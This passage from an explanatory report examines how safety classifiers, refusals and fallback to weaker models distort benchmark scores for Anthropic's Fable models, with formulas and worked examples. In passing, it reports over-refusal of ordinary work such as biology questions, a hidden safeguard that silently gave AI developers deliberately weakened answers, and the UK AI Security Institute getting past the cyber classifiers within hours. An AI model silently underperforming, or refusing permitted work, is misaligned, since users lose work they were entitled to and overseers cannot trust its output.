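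The complaints do show that the problem was real. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the release "super exciting" but the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". An Anthropic spokesperson told The Register that the company had made the safeguards too stringent. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Claburn asked it to quantify the refusals.

Individual reports also go out of date quickly. Famulare's report describes the launch version, and the Reddit posts describe the July classifier. Anthropic has since narrowed the biology classifier and released Fable 5.1, so neither is a reliable guide to what a disease modeller or a Rust programmer would experience today.

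### How a team can estimate its own rate

A team can judge how the classifiers will affect it much better by testing the model on its own work than by relying on the average rate or on complaints. This became practical once Anthropic made all its blocks visible. Nathan Lambert, who criticized the hidden safeguard, expected plenty of false positives at first, but he writes in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that it is now simple enough to try Fable in his own workflows and find out whether he is restricted.

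1. **Draw a random sample of recent tasks from the team's log.** Use whole tasks rather than single prompts, and include the dull ones. A sample of tasks that people remember will contain too many that went wrong. Someone should confirm that each task is harmless before seeing the results.

2. **Run each task in a new session with the team's normal set-up.** That means the same app or API settings, files, saved instructions and connected tools. A clean test account would have missed Famulare's problem entirely. A team that already uses Fable can skip this step and analyse its existing sessions.

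3. **Record which model answered each turn.** On the API, a refusal has the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category that identifies the classifier. For fallbacks, Bricken and colleagues recommend the field `usage.iterations`, which lists the models that handled the turn. The more obvious fallback marker in the response is missing from later turns that go straight to Opus. In Claude Code, the switch appears in a separate log event rather than in the answer, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

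4. **Calculate two rates for each kind of work.** One is the share of tasks with at least one refusal or fallback, and the other is the share of turns that Fable did not answer. A task that switches on its last turn counts fully in the first rate but hardly at all in the second.

5. **Look for the cause of each block.** Start a new session and type only "hello". If that triggers a fallback, the cause is probably in the standing material, and disconnecting tools or removing saved instructions one at a time may reveal it. If "hello" gets through, repeat the task without the file or phrase that seems most likely to be responsible.

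Suppose a team of programmers tests 60 tasks and gets these invented results. The last column gives the approximate range of true rates compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Tasks with a block | Share | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 30 | 0 | 0% | 0–10% |
| Billing software | 20 | 1 | 5% | 0–25% |
| Device drivers in C | 10 | 5 | 50% | 19–81% |
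| All | 60 | 6 | 10% | 4–21% |

The overall 10% rate is of little use to anyone on this team. The web developers can adopt Fable with few worries, though 30 tasks without a block don't rule out a rate of one in ten. The driver developers should expect frequent interruptions even if their true rate is at the bottom of its estimated range. If all five of their blocks came from one repository, the result may be specific to that repository, and the team should test others before drawing conclusions about drivers in general.

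The team could then use Fable for web pages and billing and start driver work on Opus, which at least avoids switching models partway through a task. It could also apply for trusted access if the driver work qualifies. Either way, it should keep the 60 tasks and rerun them whenever Anthropic changes a classifier, because the old results may no longer apply.

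## Scoring a benchmark when the model refuses or is swapped

In September 2026, the testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench, a set of 262 tasks in site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. A fallback model took over on 195 of them. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 22.90% when those tasks are graded as usual and 10.69% when they all count as failures. The second score implies that Fable solved 28 of the 67 tasks it finished by itself, or 41.8%.

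All three percentages are correct and come from the same runs, but two evaluators who each publish only one of them can report figures that differ by a factor of four.

### Four ways to score the same model

| Scoring option | What the evaluator does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Disables the classifiers | The ability of the underlying model |
| Fallback allowed | Lets a weaker model take over flagged tasks and counts its results | The product, for users who have fallback |
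| Refusals as failures | Gives zero for any task the main model didn't finish | What the main model delivers without help |
| Untouched tasks only | Drops every flagged task | How well the main model does when it answers |

The safeguards-off score matters to a government that wants to know how dangerous a model would be if someone stole it, and to organisations with trusted access. Most evaluators can't produce it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that nobody could test Mythos 5 independently because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public. Outside evaluators of Fable therefore have to choose among the other three scores.

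Allowing fallback gives the best estimate of the performance that someone using Claude's apps will get. Counting refusals as failures is more appropriate for a company that uses the API without fallback. It also helps anyone deciding whether Fable is worth twice the price of Opus 4.8, because Opus's answers don't count toward Fable's score.

The score on untouched tasks is the easiest to misread, because each model may be scored on a different set of tasks. It still appeals to evaluators who want to measure the underlying model but don't have access to Mythos.

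### How the scores fit together

Suppose a classifier flags a share f of the tasks in a benchmark. The deployed score is the average of the scores on flagged and unflagged tasks, weighted by the size of each group:

deployed score = (1 − f) × score on unflagged tasks + f × score on flagged tasks

If refusals count as failures, the score on flagged tasks is zero and only the first term remains. The gap between the two published scores is therefore f × the score on flagged tasks. For Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench, f is 195/262, or 74.4%, which gives:

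- score on flagged tasks: (22.90 − 10.69) / 0.744 = 16.4%, or 32 of 195
- score on unflagged tasks: 10.69 / (1 − 0.744) = 41.8%, or 28 of 67

If an evaluator publishes f and any two of the three scores, readers can calculate the third. f must be in the same unit as the score, so if the score is a percentage of tasks, f must be the share of tasks with a flag, not the share of sessions or of text. For an index that averages several benchmarks, the formula applies to each benchmark separately.

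The deployed score equals the main model's score at f = 0 and the fallback model's score at f = 1, where the fallback model handles every task. ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a program from its compiled version, is close to f = 1. Anthropic did not report a separate Fable 5 result for it because Fable 5's cyber classifiers block the benchmark's core task. Mythos 5 scored 84–93% on it and Opus 4.8 scored 79–88%.

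The formula also shows what the classifiers cost. If they make no difference to unflagged tasks, then

safeguards-off score − deployed score = f × (main model's score on flagged tasks − actual score on flagged tasks)

The loss in benchmark score is small if the classifiers flag few tasks or if the fallback model does those tasks nearly as well. A small loss therefore doesn't show that the classifiers flagged few tasks.

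### Why dropping flagged tasks biases comparisons

Suppose two models each solve 90% of ordinary programming tasks and 40% of security tasks. On a benchmark with 80 ordinary tasks and 20 security tasks, both should score 80%. If a classifier blocks all 20 security tasks for one model, and the evaluator drops those tasks from that model's score, it gets 90%, ten points more than the other model, only because its score leaves out the harder tasks.

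Dropping blocked questions from the score can also make a model look worse than it is. This happens when the classifier mostly blocks easy questions, as Fable 5's did with high-school biology at launch.

Leaving out refused tasks can change the winner of a close comparison, as a test by the software company Tessl shows. On 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0. Tessl left out another 26 tasks, less than 3% of the total, that Opus finished but Fable refused, and noted that the near-tie covered only tasks Fable had not refused. If those 26 count as zeros for Fable, its average falls to about 90.3. If Opus did as well on them as on the rest, it stays at 92.0 and wins by 1.7 points.

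The usual remedy is to score every model on the same tasks. If Fable ran 67 of the 262 tasks without a refusal or a swap, the evaluator should compare its score with other models' scores on those 67. This makes the comparison fair, but the remaining tasks may include very little of the work that a security team cares about.

This remedy is still imperfect for long tasks, because a flag can depend on what happens during the attempt. For example, a model might try the same task five times. Three attempts go smoothly, but in the other two it gets stuck, inspects parts of the system it didn't need, and triggers a classifier. Dropping the two flagged attempts removes the ones that were going badly, while a rival with no classifier still has its bad attempts counted. To avoid this, the evaluator can drop a task for every model if any attempt at it triggered a flag.

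### Terminal-Bench 2.1, worked through

Anthropic's *System Card* includes a rare comparison of the underlying model, the deployed model and the fallback model on the same benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. The benchmark has 89 tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Each model attempted every task five times, for a total of 445 trials per model.

| Model | Score |
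|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (safeguards off) | 88.0% |
| Fable 5 (fallback allowed) | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 (the fallback model) | 82.7% |

In 20.9% of Fable's trials, or about 93 of them, a classifier flagged the trial and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Mythos leads Opus by 5.3 points on average. If that lead were the same on flagged trials, the classifiers would have lowered Fable's score by 0.209 × 5.3 = 1.1 points. The actual drop appears to be 3.7 points.

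Fable should have lost about 5 successes but lost about 16. A loss that large would require a gap of 17.7 points on flagged trials (3.7 / 0.209). Three things could explain why this gap is so much larger than 5.3 points.

Mythos may have an unusually large lead on the flagged tasks. The classifiers screen for cybersecurity work, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 at skills such as developing exploits. Difficulty alone wouldn't create a larger lead, since a task that both models fail adds nothing to it. For the larger lead on flagged tasks to explain the whole loss, about 70% of Mythos's total lead over Opus would have to come from the flagged 21% of trials. That is quite plausible if those trials resemble security work.

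Switching models partway through a task may also hurt performance. Opus inherits files, a plan and perhaps a half-finished edit from a model that works differently, and it may spend effort working out what Fable was doing. The switch could instead help if Fable had already solved the hard part.

How much work a replacement model inherits depends on when the classifier fires. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on most of the company's biology benchmarks, more than half of refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median such case, the model had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. Two in five of these attempts had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for data on individual cells, so the data itself may have set off the classifier. After four commands, a replacement model would inherit little work, although the figure might be very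 different on Terminal-Bench.

The remaining explanation is chance. If the 445 trials are independent, the standard error of the difference between Mythos and Fable, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 445 + 0.843 × 0.157 / 445) ≈ 2.3 points

The 95% confidence interval for the loss is roughly −0.8 to 8.2 points (3.7 ± 4.5), which includes both the predicted 1.1 and zero. The calculation probably overstates how much the scores would change on a rerun, because both models attempted the same 89 tasks and presumably passed some every time.

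But scores do differ between runs of the same model. Harbor, which maintains the benchmark's leaderboard, got 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Anthropic got 83% using the same agent software and reasoning setting. That two-point gap is nearly as large as the 2.6-point excess that needs explaining.

The Terminal-Bench result is weak evidence that blocks lower scores by more than the average gap between models suggests, since chance could account for all of the excess. The result also doesn't show what caused the excess, if it is real. The choice of flagged tasks is the more likely cause, because Anthropic has separate evidence of a large gap in cybersecurity.

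A better experiment would give Opus 4.8 the flagged tasks from the beginning and compare the results with those from the trials it took over. If switching explained the whole 2.6-point excess, Opus would do about 12 points better when it started the task itself. Somewhat under 200 independent trials of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Rerunning the whole benchmark would take about 2,800 trials per model for the same chance of detecting the excess, because most trials would never trigger a classifier.

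Vals AI also ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 on Fable 5.1, making 267 attempts, or three per task if it used all 89 tasks. The score was 85.02% with fallback and 79.03% with the 23 fallback-assisted attempts counted as failures. That works out to 16 successes in the 23 assisted attempts (70%) and 211 in the other 244 (86%). The 17-point gap is close to the 17.7 above, but it compares different tasks rather than different models on the same tasks. With only 23 assisted attempts, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 87%.

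### How independent evaluators scored Fable 5

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, evaluated Fable 5 for Anthropic before the June launch, allowing fallback to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 ranked first on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks, with a score of 64.9, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5. Opus took over on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

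The size of that lead depends on the scoring. If Opus earned 60% of the available marks on the flagged tasks, counting those tasks as failures would lower Fable's score by about 4.8 points and leave it roughly level with GPT-5.5. This estimate is rough because the ten benchmarks have their own scales and weights, but the 5-point lead may not apply to anyone who uses Fable without fallback.

Fable's lead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, is probably more reliable. Fable scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus, with Opus answering 9% of the questions as the fallback model. If Opus got 46% of those right, counting them all as wrong would lower Fable's score by about 4 points, and Fable would still be ahead.

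Vals AI also ran the model with fallback, because the API refused so many questions on biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists four benchmarks that this mainly affected, one of which is GPQA. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives both of the company's scores:

| Test | Fallback allowed | Refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |

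On GPQA Diamond, the change moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Using the formula, we can estimate that f, the share of questions the classifiers flagged, was between about 38% and 44%. The lower bound is 93.18 − 55.56, because Opus can't have answered more than 100% of the flagged questions correctly. The upper bound is 100 − 55.56, because Fable can't have scored more than 100% on the others.

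A reader could not tell from the 93.18% alone that this had happened, because Opus answers these questions almost as well as Fable. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test, so the blocks lowered the score by about one point if the two set-ups are comparable. Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish them. A saturated benchmark is a poor test of how much a fallback lowers scores, since almost any strong model can answer the blocked questions about as well.

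The overall Vals Index barely moved because few of its points came from fallback answers. The overall score would reassure a company that wants help with contracts but badly mislead a chemist who uses the API without fallback.

The table below puts these fallback rates side by side. They depend heavily on the subject of the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Share of tasks or trials with a fallback |
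|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (office work) | Fable 5 | 2% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Fable 5 | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Fable 5 | 9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic's test | Fable 5 | 20.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, Vals AI's test | Fable 5 | 38–44%, inferred |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 74.4% |

The 2% comes from a separate Artificial Analysis post on GDPval-AA, where Fable 5 also came first. Fallback is very unlikely to explain that ranking, but on SRE Bench, Fable 5.1's ranking mostly reflects the performance of its fallback models.

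### Figures that don't add up

The results from *Agents' Last Exam* are harder to interpret. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built this benchmark of long professional tasks in 55 fields with more than 250 experts. An agent receives a task description and a virtual computer with the relevant software. It has to produce a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or a 3D model, which a program scores against material the agent can't access. Tasks this long leave plenty of time for a classifier to fire partway through.

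*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. It gives these pass rates:

| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched by the fallback | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | – |
| Together | 22.0% | 24.0% |

If 35% of tasks were diverted, the combined score should be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%, rather than 22.0%. A score of 22.0% would require about 15% of tasks to be diverted (13% to 17%, allowing for rounding). The 35% may count every flagged task while the 17.6% covers a smaller group, or the figures may come from different sets of tasks. The figures are also second-hand, so anyone quoting the combined score should first check it against the evaluators' own account.

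If the pass rates are right, Fable's lower score on the diverted tasks probably reflects the switch to a weaker model rather than harder tasks. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on all tasks than on those that weren't diverted, so it must have passed about 24% or 25% of the diverted tasks, which were evidently no harder for it than the others.

Opus 4.8 working alone passed 15.8% of the untouched tasks, slightly below the 17.6% pass rate on diverted tasks. These results don't suggest that taking over partway seriously hurt performance, but we would need Opus's score working alone on the diverted tasks to be sure.

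### The evaluator that declined

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI abstract reasoning tests, did not publish a verified score for Fable 5. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days, and the foundation declined to let it store the private test questions. The foundation said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

The concern is contamination, where test questions end up in training data and later models may remember the answers instead of working them out. Sun and colleagues released only 150 of their 1,490 tasks for the same reason. Prompts stored for 30 days may not be used for training, but an evaluator can't easily verify what happens to them, and a test set can't be made secret again after it leaks.

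None of the four scoring options helps here, because there are no results to score. Other evaluators also withheld their proprietary prompts. The independent evidence on Fable therefore comes disproportionately from public benchmarks, where contamination is a bigger worry.

### The same name on a different date

Fable 5's benchmark score could change without any change to its weights. Mercor, a company that hires experts to train and test AI models, tested it twice on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. At the June launch, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported it far ahead of every other model. After Fable 5 returned in July with the stricter cybersecurity classifier, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reported a score of 54.8%, only 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8.

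| Part of the benchmark | June | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.00 |
| Observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.34 |

Nearly all of the loss was in observability, which means finding faults from the records a running system produces. This fits Anthropic's warning that the new classifier would flag more debugging. The model solved 246 of 480 tasks in June and 243 in July on Mercor's other benchmark, APEX-Agents, which covers law, banking and consulting. A general decline in the model would probably have lowered scores on both benchmarks, so the classifier is the most likely explanation.

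The score alone doesn't show how many tasks the classifier stopped. If a stopped task scored zero, the 19-point loss means that the classifier stopped about 28% of observability tasks. If Opus took over the stopped tasks and succeeded at its overall rate of 45.3%, the classifier must have stopped about 79%. A developer choosing a debugging tool would want to know which of these was true.

Benchmarks change too. In September, Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5 at 62 on its Intelligence Index, down from 64.9 in June, and Fable 5.1 at 66. Its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* later listed Fable 5.1 at 53 with the same settings. A revision of the index most likely explains the 13-point drop. Scores from June and November may differ because of the model, the classifiers or the test, so only scores from the same version of an index are worth comparing.

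### Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

By November 2026, two leading models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, had strong safeguards. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports how both scored on GDPx, a new benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and cybersecurity. On the main leaderboard, GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%.

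Kan and colleagues thought the safety classifiers had lowered both scores, so they published a second leaderboard that excluded cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). They argue that either leaderboard could be considered correct. Classifiers make a model less useful in those fields, but it seems unfair to rate a model as less intelligent because it wasn't allowed to answer.

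Removing whole fields for every model is better than dropping only the tasks that each model refused, because all the models still take the same test. The drawback is that models get no credit for doing well in a removed field such as biology. The second leaderboard also gives partial marks in law and finance, where the main one grades only pass or fail. A model's position can therefore change for reasons unrelated to refusals, so comparing the two leaderboards doesn't show how much the classifiers lower its score.

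If all tasks count equally, Astra and Fable are about six tasks apart. A handful of additional blocked tasks for either model could produce or hide a lead of that size, so the number of refusals for each model would be more informative than a second ranking.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranked sixth overall but first in biology. Kan and colleagues suspect this is because the OpenAI and Anthropic models refuse more often. If they are right, Neon may be less capable in biology than Fable 5.2 and still be the better choice for a biologist who can't get trusted access.

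They also found that GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker classifiers than GPT-6 Astra, but that the model itself refuses tasks that the earlier classifiers blocked. These refusals make scoring harder because software can't count them as easily as a classifier's blocks. Switching off the classifiers wouldn't remove them, so even a safeguards-off score could understate what such a model can do.

Some evaluations don't need to separate what a model can do from what it is allowed to do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six met the group's standard for an employee. An employer who runs such a trial wants to know whether the work gets done, so a refusal should count as a failure unless another model finishes the job.

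### What an evaluator should report

The following details let a reader work out which of the four scores they are looking at and recalculate the others:

1. The configuration. This includes the exact model, whether fallback was on, which model served as the fallback, the reasoning effort, and the app or agent software. Artificial Analysis puts much of this in the model's name, as in "Max Effort, Default Fallback".

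2. The date of the test and the version of the benchmark. For Fable 5, "July 2026" tells a reader which cybersecurity classifier was active, and the model's name does not.

3. The fallback rate, as a count and with its unit. "23 of 267 attempts" is better than "9%", because it also shows how uncertain the result is. For its September test, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens. That can't be compared with the 8% of tasks in June, because the units differ. An index or a benchmark that covers several fields should have a separate rate for each part.

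4. Both the score with fallback allowed and the score with refusals counted as failures. If the evaluator also gives a score on untouched tasks, it should list those tasks and score the other models on them too.

5. How the evaluator looked for switches and refusals. An evaluator who reads only Claude Code's answers will credit Fable with Opus's work. The logs should be searched for every attempt, including successful ones, and a sample of the answers read for refusals by the model itself.

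## Reading a developer's published scores

Outside evaluators can usually test only one version of Fable, while Anthropic can test several and mixes their results in its launch documents. For the June system card, Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers on and Mythos 5 without them. It ran many of its weapons tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version that lacked the usual trained refusals. A headline about Fable can therefore report a score from any of these versions.

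Readers can find out which system a score describes by checking the column heading first, then the notes under the table and the passage on that benchmark, which often contain details missing from the heading.

### The summary table for Fable 5

The summary table in the June card has 26 rows, counting variants of a benchmark separately. Only four rows have scores for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fifteen have a score only for Mythos 5, and seven have one only for Fable 5. Here are nine of the rows, in percent except for GDPval-AA, which uses a rating like those in chess:

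| Benchmark | Subject | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing real software | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Many academic fields | 59.0 | – | 49.8 |
| CritPt | Research physics | 28.6 | – | 20.9 |
| BioMysteryBench, hard set | Analysing biological data | 46.1 | – | 40 |
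| HealthBench Professional | Clinical questions | 66.0 | – | 56.9 |
| FrontierCode, Diamond set | Difficult programming | – | 29.3 | 13.4 |
| GDPval-AA | Office work | – | 1932 | 1890 |

The gaps in the table mostly reflect who ran each test. Outside companies ran nearly all the Fable-only tests, using the version available to them, while Anthropic ran most of the Mythos-only tests itself. This looks more like a matter of convenience than an attempt to hide scores. However, Anthropic says it ran both models on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, but gives only Mythos 5's score.

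A missing Fable score matters more in some subjects than in others. At launch, most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 triggered a fallback, so the two BioMysteryBench rows cover work that it mostly didn't do. The two HealthBench rows are also doubtful, since the launch classifier blocked about half the medical exam questions in the unsigned June test. Humanity's Last Exam is a mixed case, since about a tenth of its questions triggered a fallback. Physics and mathematics questions were unlikely to trigger the classifiers, so the Mythos scores there are probably close to what Fable would get.

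Images can also trigger the classifiers. Anthropic found that Fable 5 did worse than Mythos 5 at reading figures from biology papers because the classifiers flagged the images. Anthropic doesn't say how much worse, and publishes only Mythos 5's scores, which were 88.9% without tools and 90.7% with them.

Readers can use the Opus 4.8 column to estimate a missing Fable score. With fallback on, Fable should score between Opus and Mythos, apart from random variation and any performance lost by switching models. For HealthBench Professional, that range is 56.9% to 66.0%. On the hard BioMysteryBench problems, Fable at launch probably scored about 40%, near the bottom of the range for those problems.

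The same method shows which rankings would hold despite fallbacks. On Humanity's Last Exam, even Opus beats GPT-5.5, which scored 41.4%, so Fable would too, however often it fell back to Opus. On CritPt, Mythos leads GPT-5.5 by only 1.5 points and leads Opus by 7.7. If Fable fell back on more than about a fifth of the problems (1.5 / 7.7), and Opus did as well on those as it does on average, GPT-5.5 would outscore Fable.

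A difference between a Fable score and a Mythos score can come from the test setup rather than from safeguards. On OfficeQA Pro, which asks questions about old US Treasury documents, Fable 5 scored 57.9% and Mythos 5 scored 67.1%. But the software company Databricks tested Fable with images of the pages, while Anthropic gave Mythos the extracted text. Opus 4.8 scored 48.1% with images and 66.2% with text, so the format probably explains the whole difference between Fable and Mythos.

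Developers themselves can mislabel which version a score belongs to. Two days after launch, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on its figures for three benchmarks.

News reports leave out more detail. Axios reported at launch that the model outscored its OpenAI and Google DeepMind competitors "on all benchmarks, per Anthropic". Anthropic's announcement said "nearly all", and its system card shows that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash beat Fable 5 on a test of financial research. A buyer who read only the news would also not know that more than half the rows in the summary table had no Fable score.

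### ProgramBench and the cybersecurity tests

Anthropic left Fable 5 out of some tests because the classifiers would have stopped it from doing them. One was ProgramBench, where the model has to rebuild compiled programs, which computers can run but people can't easily read. The model gets each program's documentation but can't use the internet or decompiling tools. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg. Anthropic left out 34 of them because even the original program failed more than a tenth of the hidden tests.

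A company that has lost the source code of an old program might want this kind of help. But attackers also study compiled programs, often because they don't have the source code. Because the task was blocked, the best estimate of the score a Fable 5 user could expect in June was Opus 4.8's, about five points below Mythos 5's.

Anthropic also gave no Fable 5 scores for its cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers fired consistently on all of them. It concluded that Fable 5 would perform almost identically to Opus 4.8. The cost to a Fable user then depends on how far Mythos is ahead of Opus:

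| Test | What the score counts | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Programs in which the model caused at least a memory-safety crash | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| ExploitBench | Steps toward a full exploit | 78% | 40% |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The models perform similarly at reproducing flaws but very differently at turning them into working attacks. With fallback, a team using Fable 5 would get a CyberGym score about six points below the published one and about a tenth of the published success rate on Firefox exploits.

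ExploitBench shows how indirect the Opus estimate is. The benchmark covers 41 flaws and awards up to 16 "flags" per attempt, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Fable 5's safeguards triggered on 407 of 410 attempts, which is strong evidence that a Fable user would not get Mythos's 78%. Their score could still differ from Opus 4.8's 40%. Opus 4.8 earned that score with its safeguards off, and the public version's cyber safeguards could lower it. But Opus would start from whatever progress Fable had made before the switch, which could raise it.

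An API customer without fallback would do even worse. Anthropic also ran cyber evaluations with Fable 5 set to block requests instead of passing them to Opus, and reported at launch that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. The same weights can score 78%, roughly 40%, or close to zero, depending on the safeguards around them.

### Why developers test without safeguards

A developer has good reason to publish the highest of these scores. To decide what protection a model needs, it has to know what would happen if that protection failed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took only a few hours to get past Fable 5's cyber classifiers for single questions, though not for complete long attacks. Someone could also steal the weights, and the Glasswing partners have the model with its cyber safeguards lifted.

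A deployed score would hide this danger. If the classifiers catch everything, Fable 5 scores the same as Opus 4.8, and a careless reader might conclude that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one. Anthropic does conclude that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, but this holds only while the classifiers work, so the Mythos scores are needed as well.

Buyers need to know how much work the product will do with its classifiers running, which a safeguards-off score doesn't measure. The gap between that score and the product's performance also tends to be largest where the score is most impressive, because those fields have the strictest classifiers. A startling result in cybersecurity or biology is therefore a poor guide to what a Fable subscriber will get.

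According to a note under the June table, Fable scores "slightly lower" than Mythos on certain benchmarks because of fallback. "Slightly lower" fits the four rows that list both scores, where the largest gap is 3.7 points, on Terminal-Bench. But the summary table can't show the largest gaps, because it has no Fable scores for biology or medicine and no cybersecurity tests.

### Does Fable match Mythos when nothing is blocked?

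Anthropic said at launch that in sessions without fallback, Fable 5's performance was "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5". This is plausible because the two models have the same weights, and the published scores are consistent with it. The models scored within half a point of each other on both SWE-bench tests. They tied on OSWorld-Verified and on Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and data tasks, where both succeeded in 61.7% of attempts.

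Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differed slightly on Toolathlon, where each model tried every task three times. Mythos solved 63 tasks all three times, while Fable solved 60. But Fable solved 74 tasks at least once, compared with 72 for Mythos. Occasional switches to a weaker model could make Fable less consistent, although chance could easily produce differences this small.

None of these scores tests the claim directly, because Fable's averages may include tasks that Opus finished. Terminal-Bench is the only benchmark in the June summary table for which Anthropic gives a fallback rate. A better test would compare Fable and Mythos only on tasks that no classifier flagged.

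The claim also had at least one exception. While the safeguard on frontier AI development was still hidden, a session with a deliberately weakened answer could count as one in which Fable performed like Mythos. This affected very little traffic, but the claim was wrong for AI developers.

### Fable 5.1 and the shared column

In September, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in a single column of its summary table, and did the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Only the row for the newest Terminal-Bench shows two scores for each pair. For everything else, readers have to look up the individual benchmark, and the set-up varies:

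| Benchmark | Version and safeguards | Fallback rate given |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Fable 5.1, blocked tasks score zero | None |
| HealthBench | Fable 5.1, Opus 5 answers blocked requests | None |
| Toolathlon Verified | Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 takes over | 3.4% of trials |
| ProgramBench with several agents | Fable 5.1, Opus 5 takes over | 72% of episodes, under 1% of turns |
| Cybersecurity tests | Mythos 5.1, safeguards off | Not applicable |

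Changes in score are hard to interpret when two models share a column. In June, Mythos 5 scored 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. In September, the Fable 5/Mythos 5 column listed 57.8%. The lower score might come from Fable with fallback, from a different test set-up or from chance, and readers can't tell which from the heading.

A few extra numbers can help readers interpret the Toolathlon scores. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 77.8% of its 324 trials, behind Opus 5 at 80.6%, which looks odd because Fable is the stronger model. But Anthropic ran Opus 5 with its classifiers disabled, while Fable's classifiers sent 11 trials to Opus 4.8 and stopped another four. The four stopped trials counted as failures.

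Opus 5 succeeded in nine more trials than Fable 5.1. If the four stopped trials had all succeeded, Fable would have reached 79.0%. The 11 fallback trials probably lowered Fable's score only slightly, since Opus 4.8 scored 79.9% by itself. The safeguards could explain the whole gap only if at least five of those 11 trials failed when Fable would have completed them. More likely, the safeguards explain about one percentage point of the gap, and the rest is chance or a real weakness.

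On ProgramBench, a fallback happened in 72% of episodes but affected less than 1% of turns. Fable apparently resumed work after each blocked turn in this test. In Claude's apps, Opus keeps the rest of the conversation after a switch, so it would normally have handled many more turns. Anthropic also used Opus 5 as the only fallback model, whereas the public product sends cyber requests to Opus 4.8. So the score doesn't describe what a user of the apps would get, even though the classifiers were on. Anthropic advises using these results only to compare ways of organising the agents.

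The September card also gives Fable 5 an ordinary ProgramBench score of 86.3%, although Anthropic had declined to report one in June. The passage doesn't explain how the safeguards were set, so a buyer can't conclude from the score that Fable 5 can now do this work unaided.

Two generations of a model can also be scored under different rules. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks such as updating customer records, Fable 5 scored 17.05% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Fable 5 got zero for every task on which its safeguards intervened, while fallback models could finish such tasks for Fable 5.1. The rule change probably explains little of the improvement. Opus 4.8 scored 15.5% on this benchmark in June, so allowing fallback would add about 1.6 points for every 10% of tasks that the classifiers blocked.

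A developer's labels for the same score sometimes contradict each other. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 79% on OfficeQA and 67.1% on its harder subset with the production classifiers on. In September, it gave the same two scores but stated that it had run Mythos 5 without those classifiers. One of the labels must be wrong, though the scores might barely change either way, because questions about Treasury documents are unlikely to trigger many blocks.

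### Fable 5.2 and the missing fallback models

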